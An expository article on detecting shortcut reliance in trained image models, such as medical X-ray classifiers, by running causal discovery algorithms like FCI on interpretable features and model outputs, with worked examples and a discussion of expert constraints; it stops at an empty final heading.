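# Using expert causal knowledge to detect shortcut reliance in trained models

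## What is shortcut reliance, and why bring in causal knowledge to find it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns to predict from a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. The model scores well as long as the cue accompanies the answer, and fails when it no longer does. Many of the known cases come from medical imaging, because an X-ray reflects the machine, the ward and the staff's decisions as well as the patient's body. One proposed way to find shortcuts in a trained model combines statistics on its outputs with expert knowledge about causes.

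A hip-fracture detector from New York is a well-documented example. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on test images from the same hospitals. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with a fracture above a random image without one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) The same kind of network could also predict which scanner model took an X-ray, with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. Of the 19 facts recorded about patients and hospital procedures, 15 were associated with fracture.

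The researchers then paired each fracture image with a fracture-free image from a similar patient, so that these facts no longer helped predict fracture. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Also matching on body mass, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added the scanner, the department and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than chance. This drop can be attributed to the patient and hospital variables together, but not to the scanner specifically. However, another group's detector, trained on Australian emergency patients and on images cropped to the hip joint, kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of test, though with fewer variables to match on.

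### Association, reliance and acceptability

Three questions about a cue like the scanner are easy to confuse: whether it is correlated with the model's output, whether the model relies on it, and whether the model should rely on it.

A feature is associated with a model's output if knowing the feature helps to guess the output. Reliance is a stronger relation, in which changing the feature while holding everything else fixed changes the output. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no accepted causal link to it, so the prediction can fail when conditions change. A *legitimate feature* is one that experts accept as a proper basis for the model's decision. For a fracture detector, a visible break in the bone is a legitimate feature and the type of scanner is a shortcut.

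A dataset can contain a shortcut that no model uses. A model can also carry information about a shortcut internally without using it in its decisions, as Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*. People often mistake the presence of this information for its use. For example, *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists the hip study as a case of scanner identity predicting fracture with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score in that study measured how well the network could tell which scanner had taken an image.

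Whether a model should rely on a feature depends partly on what the model is for. Badgeley and colleagues see no harm in a fully automatic system using patient and hospital variables. They object when the model advises a radiologist who already knows that the patient is old and has just had a fall, because the radiologist then counts the same evidence twice. In their simulation, combining the image model's prediction with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that used both together. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers generally judge a correlation by its practical effects, and they conclude that its desirability is not a fixed statistical property.

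Even a feature with no causal influence on the disease can be acceptable for a model to use. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetic disposition that causes both a patient's symptoms and a visible change in a brain scan. The change in the scan does not cause the symptoms, but both effects of the disposition are biologically stable, so a model that uses the scan to predict the diagnosis may work well anywhere. Scanner information can also be relevant to a case, even though it looks like pure nuisance, because it can carry information about severity or referral, according to Phuntsho and colleagues.

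### What accuracy and importance scores leave open

Consider an example with three variables: whether a patient has a disease, which scanner took the image, and what the model predicts. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill, and the hospital sends 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy to a portable scanner. One model bases its predictions on the lesion and is right 80% of the time, whether the patient is ill or healthy and whichever scanner took the image. Another does not use the lesion and labels every portable image as diseased.

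| | Model that reads the lesion | Model that reads the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out patients | 80% | 80% |
| Positive results, portable scanner | 68% | 100% |
| Positive results, fixed scanner | 32% | 0% |
| Positive results among the ill, portable scanner | 80% | 100% |
| Positive results among the ill, fixed scanner | 80% | 0% |
| Accuracy if the hospital assigns scanners at random | 80% | 50% |

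Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two models, because the held-out patients went through the same triage as the rest. Testing whether a model's results are associated with the scanner cannot distinguish them either, because even the lesion reader gives more than twice as many positive results on the portable scanner, where more of the patients are ill. The difference shows only among patients with the same disease status, or after the hospital changes how it assigns patients to scanners.

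Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested a version of this example with real images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. The researchers had scans of 295 people, with and without narrowed leg arteries, from two machines of the same product line, and they varied how strongly the machine correlated with the disease in the training set. When there was no correlation, the classifier performed consistently across all test sets. When the correlation was −0.5, it did well on test sets where the correlation was the same or stronger, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. Some bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. This bias can't be detected with a test set that has the same correlation as the training set.

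A very high score can even be a sign that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays. One was trained on a public collection in which contrast and sharpness differed between positive and negative images. It scored a perfect 1.00 on its internal test but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The other was trained on a collection without those differences. It scored only 0.78 on its internal test but 0.75 to 0.79 on outside collections.

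Feature-importance scores are meant to measure how much each input contributes to a model's output, but some measure only association. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, imagine a model that relies on the lungs in an X-ray and ignores a hospital's marker in the corner. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where the marker is correlated with pneumonia, a method that correlates features with outputs will flag the marker even though the model doesn't use it. They then created this kind of mismatch with artificial images, reversing a cue's correlation with the label between training and the audit. The correlational method got the direction of the cue's effect right in 18% of cases, compared with 92% for a method that uses the model's internal activations and gradients.

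Access to the model's internals does not guarantee that shortcut reliance can be detected, however. Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures, and trained classifiers to tell dogs from cats. These classifiers learned the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 on test pictures with the same link and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Other classifiers were trained on pictures where the watermark carried no information, or on pictures without it. Five popular importance methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance for all the classifiers, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. The experiment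 covers one type of network and default settings, so it does not show that every importance measure fails. But a high score on a suspicious region is weak evidence of reliance, and even a perfect measure of reliance would not show whether the reliance is acceptable.

### The vocabulary of causal graphs

To separate what drives the output from what merely goes with it, we need a way to write down causes. A *causal graph* shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each *direct cause* to its effect. Whether a cause is "direct" depends on which variables are on the graph. A light switch is a direct cause of the light until the electric current between them is added to the graph. Unlike correlations, arrows have a direction. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give the example of a flagpole, whose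 height explains the length of its shadow but is not explained by it, although each predicts the other.

Grey hair and reading glasses go together because age brings both. Among people of the same age the link largely disappears, so the two are *conditionally independent* given age. In the table above, the lesion reader's output is conditionally independent of the scanner given the disease, which is why its rate among the ill is 80% on both machines. If nobody has recorded age, it becomes a *hidden common cause*, and the data show a link between grey hair and glasses without the reason for it. Severity of illness can be a hidden common cause for the lesion reader. Suppose the sickest patients have the largest lesions, and get the portable scanner because they cannot stand. The model will then find more disease on portable images, even among the ill, without using the scanner. Unless someone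 has recorded severity, the model will wrongly appear to rely on the scanner.

A variable with two arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram is a *collider*, and comparing cases with the same value of a collider can create a link between its causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. In its simplified equation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are unrelated. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 130. The one who ate 100 grams would be expected to have a reading of 125 without diabetes, so breakfast accounts for the result. The one who ate 20 grams would be expected to have a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is the likelier explanation. Among patients with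 the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Shapley values, a standard importance score, gave carbohydrates a negative weight in this example, as if eating them protected against the disease.

Two assumptions connect graphs with data. Under the *Markov assumption*, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, among cases that agree on all its direct causes. This requires a graph that includes every common cause. Under the *faithfulness assumption*, every independence in the data comes from a missing connection in the graph, not from two influences that happen to cancel.

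The model in the breakfast example can violate faithfulness. If it has learned the equation, it will subtract 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate from the reading before making its prediction. It relies on the breakfast entry, since changing the entry while keeping the reading fixed would change the output. Across patients, though, the output is independent of breakfast, because the subtraction removes exactly what breakfast added. An audit that treats independence as proof of no influence would miss this reliance. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in nature, but training can reward it. This reliance does no harm, and Clark and colleagues advise against "correcting" a model that uses one feature only to remove noise from another.

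Even when both assumptions hold, several graphs can fit the same data. For example, rain wets the road, and a wet road makes cars skid. Rain and skidding are correlated, but they become independent once we know how wet the road is. The same pattern would hold if skidding made the road wet and the wet road caused rain, or if the wet road caused both. Of the graphs with these two links, only the collider, in which rain and skidding both make the road wet, implies a different pattern. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no amount of further observation can distinguish them. People reject the absurd graphs because they already know something about weather and cars.

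An auditor has knowledge of this kind too. A model computes its output from a finished image, so the output cannot have caused the disease or the choice of scanner. A radiologist may know more, for instance that the severity of an illness affects which scanner the patient gets. Sani and colleagues proposed an audit that can use such knowledge. The auditor records human-readable features of each image, such as "fluid in the lung", along with the model's output, written Ŷ to distinguish it from the true answer Y. The auditor then runs a causal discovery algorithm on these records. This requires the model's predictions but no access to the model itself. The data show which features are associated with the output, and expert knowledge helps the auditor judge which of those features cause it and whether the model's reliance on them is acceptable.

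## How does an audit by causal discovery work, step by step?

The audit that Sani and colleagues first posted in 2020, and later revised, uses an existing causal discovery algorithm on a new kind of data. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way to predict the true answer Y from low-level inputs X, such as the pixels of an image.
2. For each image, record the model's prediction Ŷ and a short list of interpretable features Z, such as "fluid in the lung" or "curved beak".
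3. Run the FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference) on Z and Ŷ, with the single constraint that Ŷ does not cause any of the features in Z.
4. Read from the resulting graph which features cause Ŷ, which may cause it, and which do not.

The graph leaves out both the pixels and the true answer. Because the model computes its output, Ŷ, from pixels, a graph of wing shapes and beaks is only what the researchers call an "intentionally coarse approximation". They assume that Ŷ ≈ g(Z̃₁, …, Z̃ₛ, ε), where g is a fairly simple function, each Z̃ is a high-level property of the image and ε is random noise. The auditor has records of only some of these properties, so the method needs an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, such as FCI.

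### How FCI builds the graph

FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It first deletes edges and then works out the direction of those that remain.

FCI decides whether to delete an edge by testing whether the two variables it connects are independent. It tests them across all cases, then among cases that agree on one other variable, then among cases that agree on two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, FCI deletes the edge and stores the variables held fixed in that test, called the *separating set*. For example, suppose the auditor has recorded disease and scanner for the model from the previous section that reads the lesion. Scanner and output are associated across all cases, but the association disappears once disease is held fixed, so FCI deletes the edge between them and stores disease as the separating set. For the model that reads the scanner, the association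 remains, so the edge stays.

Real data are never perfectly balanced, so each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if the variables were independent. FCI treats two variables as independent when the p-value is above a chosen threshold. However, Hahn, Zajak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* that failing to reject independence does not confirm it, because the sample may be too small to reveal the association. Wrongly treating two variables as independent can lead to further mistakes and make the whole graph wrong.

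Hidden variables also make the search longer. Without them, FCI can separate two variables that have no direct connection by holding fixed only variables that share an edge with either of them. This may not be enough when there are hidden variables, so FCI runs an extra round of tests with a wider choice of variables to hold fixed and then orients all the edges again, as *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains.

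The second stage starts with a circle, meaning "undecided", at both ends of every remaining edge. FCI looks for chains A – B – C where no edge joins A and C, and checks whether B was in their separating set. If it was not, B must be a collider, so FCI draws arrowheads at B from both sides. A and C were independent without B held fixed, which couldn't happen if B passed an influence from one to the other or caused both. If B was in the separating set, it cannot be a collider, because holding a collider fixed creates a link instead of removing one.

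These findings determine further marks. For example, if an arrowhead points from A into B, and B is not a collider, then the edge between B and C must point away from B. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) lists several such rules and cites a 2008 proof that the full set of ten is sound and complete. If all the independence decisions are correct and the assumptions hold, every mark FCI draws is correct, and it leaves undecided only the marks that the independences do not determine.

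### What the edges mean

The result is a *partial ancestral graph*, or PAG, which shows the features shared by all the causal structures that fit the independences. A tail at a variable's end of an edge means that the variable causes the other, directly or through other variables, in every one of those structures. An arrowhead means that it does so in none of them, and a circle means that it does so in some but not others.

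The constraint puts an arrowhead at Ŷ on every edge that reaches it, so an auditor only has to look at the mark next to the feature:

| Edge | Mark at the feature | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Tail | The feature is a cause of the output |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Circle | The feature is a cause of the output, or the two have a hidden common cause, or both |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Arrowhead | The feature is not a cause of the output, and the two have a hidden common cause |
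| No edge | None | The two are independent once some set of recorded features is held fixed |

A feature with no edge to the output may still influence it through another recorded feature. For example, age could change a fracture detector's prediction only by thinning the bone.

The edge Z → Ŷ is the strongest claim, since it rules out a hidden common cause. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains how data can rule one out. In an X-ray version of its example, heart failure and lung cancer are unrelated, but each can cause fluid in the lung, so fluid is a collider between them. Both diseases are associated with the model's output, but both associations vanish among patients with the same fluid status. If fluid and the output also had a hidden common cause, fluid would be a collider between that cause and heart failure too.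 Comparing patients with the same fluid status would then create an association between heart failure and the output. No such association appears, so there is no hidden common cause, and FCI draws fluid → Ŷ.

The possible cause, Z o→ Ŷ, is much weaker. FCI draws it when the auditor has recorded only one feature and that feature is associated with the output. If the auditor had recorded only the scanner, FCI would have drawn scanner o→ Ŷ for both the model that relies on the lesion and the model that relies on the scanner.

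### A worked example with four shapes

Sani and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial images, for which they know what determines the true answer. Each image can contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), along with random noise in the pixels. An imaginary research subject looks at the image and responds (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). The variables have these probabilities, where expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability:

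- H is present with probability U, and V with probability 1 − U. The simulation draws U at random between 0 and 1 for each image.
- C is present in half of the images, independently of both bars.
- R is present with probability expit(0.75H + 0.5C).
- Y is 1 with probability expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C).

The response therefore depends only on vertical bars and circles. Its probability is 38% with neither shape, 78% with a circle alone, 88% with a vertical bar alone and 98% with both. The best rule is to predict a response whenever at least one of the two is present, which is right 81.4% of the time. The researchers generated 5,000 images and trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the pixels. It scored 81% on 2,000 test images. No rule that ignores circles could score above 75%, so the network must have learned something close to the best rule. The calculations below assume it learned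 exactly the best rule.

The researchers left the circle off the feature list for the audit, just as an expert might overlook something that matters to a real model. They ran FCI on only H, V, R and Ŷ, which form six pairs. The equations imply that FCI will remove the edge from two of these pairs.

**H and Ŷ.** Both bars depend on U, so a vertical bar appears in a third of images with a horizontal bar and two thirds of images without one. The network therefore predicts a response for 67% of images with a horizontal bar and 83% of images without one. But H is independent of Ŷ given V. The network always predicts a response when there is a vertical bar. Otherwise it predicts one only if there is a circle, which is half the time with or without a horizontal bar.

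**V and R.** Rectangles appear in 62% of images with a vertical bar and 67% of images without one. This difference also comes from U, because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely. Whether or not there is a vertical bar, rectangles appear in 73% of images with a horizontal bar and 56% of images without one, so V is independent of R given H.

The other four edges remain because nothing on the list can separate those pairs. H and V share a hidden common cause, U. H influences R, and V influences Ŷ. R and Ŷ are linked because circles, which are unrecorded, make both more likely. This last link is faint in the raw data, where 65% of images with a predicted response have a rectangle, compared with 62% of the rest. The route through the bars cancels much of the route through the circle, so a strict significance threshold could delete the edge. The link is clearer among images without a vertical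 bar, where the figures are 73% and 62%.

The four remaining edges form a ring, H – V – Ŷ – R – H. Each variable in the ring sits between two others that have no edge, so FCI can check all four for colliders:

| Variable | Its neighbours | Separating set of the neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | H and Ŷ | V | Not a collider |
| H | V and R | H | Not a collider |
| R | H and Ŷ | V | Collider |
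| Ŷ | V and R | H | Collider |

The collider at R puts arrowheads at R on its edges with H and Ŷ, and the collider at Ŷ puts arrowheads at Ŷ on its edges with V and R. The edge between R and Ŷ now has an arrowhead at both ends (R ↔ Ŷ), while the edge between V and Ŷ has one only at Ŷ (V o→ Ŷ). No other rule applies, so the remaining circles stay.

The graph that Sani and colleagues obtained from the trained network supports the same conclusions. The vertical bar is a possible cause of the output, the rectangle is not a cause, and the edge R ↔ Ŷ shows that the list is missing something relevant. Glymour and colleagues use a similar pattern to show how FCI can detect an unmeasured variable. However, the graph doesn't identify what is missing. It also doesn't prove that the network uses the vertical bar, since a hidden common cause of V and Ŷ would fit the same independences.

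The paper's text and equations differ slightly on the simulation. In the text, the horizontal bar is described as "marginally independent" of the response, meaning independent when nothing is held fixed, but under the equations the subject responds to 69% of images with a horizontal bar and 81% of images without one. If H and Ŷ were marginally independent, their separating set would be empty. Because V would not be in it, FCI would treat V as a collider and draw V ↔ Ŷ. The audit would then miss the network's reliance on V, the only recorded feature it uses. The rectangle is also described as independent of the response given the circle, but the route through the two bars leaves a weak link between the rectangle and the response.

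FCI places both arrowheads at Ŷ from the data alone, so this example doesn't need the one expert constraint. The constraint would matter if the rectangle were also missing from the list. FCI would then find the chain H – V – Ŷ, with V not a collider, and could not orient either edge from the data. The constraint would add the arrowhead at Ŷ, giving V o→ Ŷ. But the result would no longer show any sign of the circle, even though the network relies on it as much as before. FCI detected the missing circle only because the circle also influenced a shape on the list.

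### Birds and chest X-rays

The researchers also audited two networks trained on real images. For the first, they used a public collection of 11,788 bird photographs, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as eye colour and wing shape. They grouped the species into nine broad classes, such as sparrows, and cut the larger classes to about the size of the others, which left 3,538 images. A ResNet18 trained on 2,489 of these reached 86.57% accuracy on 529 test images.

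With all 312 attributes, FCI would have had too few images for each combination of values, so the researchers merged them into 26, for example by combining the four possible back patterns into one variable. They also merged similar values, so that grey, black and brown became one category and red, yellow and orange another. Merging makes the tests more reliable, but it prevents the audit from showing whether the network distinguishes red birds from yellow ones.

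Chance patterns in the data can distort the result of a single FCI run, so the researchers ran it on 50 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn from the dataset with replacement). They used a significance threshold of 0.05 and held at most four variables fixed in each test. They counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause of the network's output. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape. Throat colour was a weaker candidate, and most other attributes had no stable connection to the output.

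The second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. A radiologist had marked only 120 images in the dataset as pneumonia, and the researchers added 120 control images whose reports mentioned no findings. They dropped one control image for missing information, which left 239 images. The features were seven findings extracted automatically from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid (effusion), infiltration, a mass, a nodule, and air around the lung (pneumothorax). The paper reports 74.55% accuracy on 50 held-out images. That figure is impossible with 50 images, but it matches 41 correct out of 55.

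Across 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the stable causes or possible causes. Their edges varied between Z → Ŷ (cause) and Z o→ Ŷ (possible cause). The stability score counts both equally, so a high score means that FCI regularly failed to rule a feature out as a cause, not necessarily that it identified the feature as one.

For comparison, the researchers applied two importance methods to the same networks. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single image. Both highlighted the body of the bird or large areas of the lung. A map of highlighted areas cannot distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, because both are in the same place, and it describes only one image at a time. The causal graph at least presents the result in terms that an ornithologist or a doctor can assess.

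Sani and colleagues judged the results by their plausibility, which does not establish that they are correct. They found the X-ray result reassuring because the three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia, but noted that they had no expertise in birds or lungs and that the true causes of the networks' outputs were unknown. We would also expect a plausible result from a network that had learned a shortcut. Suppose the pneumonia network relied on the scanner, and the hospital used the portable scanner for its sickest patients, who would also be more likely to have fluid in their lungs. The network's output would then be associated with effusion, and FCI could easily draw effusion o→ Ŷ. An auditor would see a sensible medical finding and approve the network.

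The choice of control images makes this problem worse. The researchers selected images with no findings, so all seven features are absent from every control image, and any X-ray with a finding is a pneumonia X-ray. A network that could tell the two groups apart by any means, including differences in how the images were taken, would predict pneumonia more often when a finding was present.

The bootstrap samples also seem to come from the full datasets, including the networks' training images. A network may have memorised some of those images' labels, and its output for them would then reflect the labels more than the features it would use on a new patient.

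### Features that nobody recorded

The two experiments could not have found a shortcut involving the scanner or the lighting, because neither was on the list of features. Repeating the analysis on 50 or 100 samples does not help, since the same features are missing from every sample. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest recording lighting conditions and scanner settings in future.

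A hidden common cause in the graph can be a warning that a feature is missing from the list, as it was for the circle. The warning appears only if the missing feature also influences a listed one. A hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray may have no connection to any recorded finding, so the graph for a network that relied on it could still have no ↔ edges at the output. Even when the warning appears, the auditor has to guess what the missing feature is.

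Sani and colleagues considered several ways of extracting features from images automatically and found none suitable. Some methods produced abstract numerical summaries with no clear meaning, and another needed images in which people had already labelled the objects. Automatically extracted features can also be exact functions of one another, which most causal discovery algorithms cannot handle. The researchers concluded that choosing features may require human judgement.

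An auditor who has access to the model's internals, not just its predictions, can estimate how much the list leaves out. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a layer's internal activations into the share that each recorded concept explains, the share that the true answer explains, and a remainder. A large remainder may mean that the model has learned a shortcut that is missing from the list, or that it represents the listed concepts in a way that a linear method cannot capture. Like the edge R ↔ Ŷ, the remainder cannot identify the missing feature. But it can reveal gaps that FCI would miss, because it doesn't depend on the missing feature influencing a recorded one.

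### Later variants

In *CHIME*, Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) used the model's behaviour to guide the choice of features. They used an importance method to highlight the parts of each image that seemed to influence the model's output, and paid crowd workers to describe what they saw there. The 58 workers who completed the task produced 565 descriptions of 275 images, covering objects, parts of objects, colours and shapes. A feature can therefore enter the audit even if no expert thought of it beforehand. However, it must be visible in a highlighted patch, so workers are unlikely to identify overall brightness. The importance method must also highlight the right patches, and the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it does.

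CHIME builds its causal graph in one of two ways, neither of which uses FCI. One version uses common-sense templates, in which an object influences its colour, its shape and the model's output, and colour and shape also influence the output. Every concept that the workers named therefore gets an arrow to the output by assumption, and the data only determine the arrow's strength. The other version uses an algorithm that compares two variables at a time. Neither version has anything like FCI's ↔ edge, so an association that comes from an unrecorded feature can be mistaken for an effect.

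The researchers tested CHIME on networks they had trained on images of kitchen utensils, with a planted colour for each class. With the templates, CHIME worked well for dinner cutlery, which they had shown in bronze on a black background. Light bronze and black were the two strongest concepts. For teaspoons on yellow, yellow came third, just behind green. For fish slices on green, the top five concepts included blue but not green, although only a few images in that class had a blue background.

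They also collected new images showing the strongest concepts for each class and checked whether the model assigned them to that class. It did so in 34% to 41% of cases on average, depending on the settings. With three classes, random guessing would achieve 33%. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the models use the concepts they collected.

A more recent method keeps FCI and adds a way to explain individual predictions. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) uses tables of data instead of images. The method splits each feature into categories, such as "male" and "female", and runs FCI with the constraint that the outcome causes nothing else. Because "male" and "female" determine each other exactly, it runs FCI twice, leaving out a different category each time, and merges the two graphs. It then treats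 each category and each outcome as an argument, and each edge as a relation between two arguments. One argument supports the other if they are positively correlated and attacks it if they are negatively correlated. The final step looks for sets of features that do not attack each other and can defend themselves against attacks from outside the set.

On records of 891 Titanic passengers, the method produced one set that included being male, travelling third class and not surviving, and another that included being female, travelling first class and surviving. Being younger than six and a half appeared in both sets. In a second test, on the medical records of 768 women, some with diabetes, the method linked diabetes to high glucose, high insulin and high body mass.

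The outcome in these graphs is what actually happened to the passenger or patient, so they explain survival and diabetes rather than a model. Each is a *world graph*, which describes how features relate to the true answer. An audit for shortcuts needs a *model graph*, which describes how features relate to the model's output. The auditor could produce one with the same steps by replacing the true outcome with Ŷ. The researchers support their results by showing that SHAP and a decision tree single out many of the same features, but a feature can be a good predictor of survival without a given model relying on it. They have not compared their graphs with a known causal structure, and *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), their earlier paper introducing the two runs of FCI, reports no such test either.

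## What does the expert's knowledge decide?

The audit in the previous section used one piece of expert knowledge, that the model's output does not cause any of the recorded features. Experts usually know much more, and their knowledge can enter an audit at two points. During the search, it limits which graphs the algorithm can return. After the search, experts can use it to judge whether the model should be using the features that drive its output. They can apply a statement such as "the scanner has no effect on the disease" at either point, but it can ruin the search even though it is useful for judging the result.

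### Constraints on the search

Experts can state what they know about causal structure in several forms:

| Constraint | Example from a chest X-ray audit | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden arrow | The choice of scanner does not affect the patient's age | No arrow from scanner to age |
| Required arrow | Severity affects the choice of scanner | An arrow from severity to scanner |
| Root variable | Nothing else on the list affects age | No arrows into age |
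| Sink variable | The model's output affects nothing on the list | No arrows out of Ŷ |
| Tiers | Age comes first, then severity, then scanner, then output | No arrows from a later tier to an earlier one |

Root variables, sink variables and tiers are shorthand for lists of forbidden arrows. Sorting twelve variables into four tiers of three forbids 54 arrows and is much easier for a doctor than judging every pair. Sani and colleagues constrained Ŷ to be a sink, which is equivalent to putting all the features in one tier and Ŷ in a later one.

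Forbidding an arrow from the scanner to Ŷ is a weaker claim than forbidding any edge between them. Even if the scanner does not cause Ŷ, the two may have a hidden common cause, so the graph can still contain scanner ↔ Ŷ. An expert who rules out any edge between them is claiming that they become independent once some set of recorded variables is held fixed.

### How tiers change the search

*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) analyses tiered FCI, a version of FCI that uses tiers. Researchers had already implemented and applied the algorithm but had proved little about it. The tiers affect which independence tests it runs and how it orients the edges.

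Suppose an auditor has recorded how ill each patient was on admission, which scanner took the image, and a network's output. The hospital sends 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases to a portable scanner, and the rest to a fixed one. The network has learned to recognise the scanner. It gives a positive result for 98% of images from the portable scanner and 2% of images from the fixed one, regardless of how ill the patient is.

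The output Ŷ is positive for 79% of severe cases and 21% of mild cases, so it is associated with severity. The association disappears among patients who had the same scanner, so FCI removes the edge between severity and Ŷ and stores the scanner as the separating set. This leaves the chain severity – scanner – Ŷ, in which the scanner is not a collider. If the auditor's only constraint is that Ŷ is a sink, FCI returns severity o–o scanner o→ Ŷ, which means the scanner is only a possible cause of the output.

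Now the auditor adds that severity on admission comes before the choice of scanner. Tiered FCI puts an arrowhead at the scanner on its edge with severity. A second arrowhead there, on the scanner's edge with Ŷ, would make the scanner a collider, which the tests have already ruled out. So that mark must be a tail, and the graph becomes severity o→ scanner → Ŷ. The scanner is now a definite cause of the output, even though the expert said nothing about the network. Tiers often orient further edges indirectly like this. In an example without hidden common causes, *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) shows tiers orienting two edges directly and two more through the usual rules.

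Tiers also make some tests unnecessary. Bang and Didelez prove that if any set of recorded variables separates two variables, some separating set contains no variable from a later tier than both. Tiered FCI therefore never needs to hold the output fixed when it tests severity against scanner. Ordinary FCI does run that test, which risks an error. Among patients with a positive result, 99% of severe cases and 92% of mild cases had the portable scanner, compared with 80% and 20% overall. In a sample of 100 patients, a test could easily fail to detect the small difference among positive patients. FCI would then delete the edge between severity and scanner, and the scanner would again be a possible cause.

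Bang and Didelez describe two versions of the algorithm. The simple version uses tiers only to skip tests, while the full version also uses them to orient edges. If every test result is correct, the simple version returns the same graph as ordinary FCI. They expect it to make fewer mistakes on real data, because tiers had this benefit in earlier work without hidden common causes, but they did not test this. The full version is sound, meaning that its marks are correct if the tiers and test results are. It is not known whether it finds every mark that the tiers and the data together imply.

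Venkateswaran and Perković (2024), in *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge*, show that the standard rules can miss arrows that expert knowledge implies. In their example with four variables, A, B, C and D, 35 graphs fit the same independences. If an expert says that C does not cause B, only 13 remain. All 13 contain the arrow A → D, but the standard rules do not produce it. They add new rules that do, and prove that their procedure finds everything that follows from the expert's knowledge in certain settings. They have no general proof, but their simulations found no counterexample. They also note that an arrow does not generally exclude a hidden common cause of the two variables it connects. The arrow in the scanner example does exclude one, for the same reason as in the heart-failure example in the previous section.

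A missed orientation leaves a feature labeled a "possible cause" when the evidence would justify "cause". This makes the audit less informative but not wrong. No orientations are missed if the only constraint is that Ŷ is a sink, because the standard rules are known to be complete when an expert settles all the marks at a single variable.

In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024) measured how much tiers help when the true graph is known. They used three tiers available in almost any fairness study, with sensitive variables such as gender and ethnicity first, other features second, and the outcome last. They generated data from eight known graphs, with samples of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cases, and repeated each setting 30 times. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong edges as a percentage of the number of edges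 in the true graph.

| Algorithm | Correct edges, no tiers | Correct edges, tiers | Wrong edges, no tiers | Wrong edges, tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

PC works like FCI but assumes no hidden common causes. Hill climbing changes one edge at a time to improve a score, and LiNGAM uses the shape of the random noise to infer edge directions. Wrong edges drop partly because the tiers forbid many of them. PC gained least, but Cohausz and colleagues applied the tiers only at the end of its run, to edges it had left without a direction, whereas tiered FCI uses them to choose its tests. They also scored PC with tiers against a more detailed true graph than PC without tiers, so the two figures for correct edges are not directly comparable.

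### Why knowledge about the world should not constrain the output

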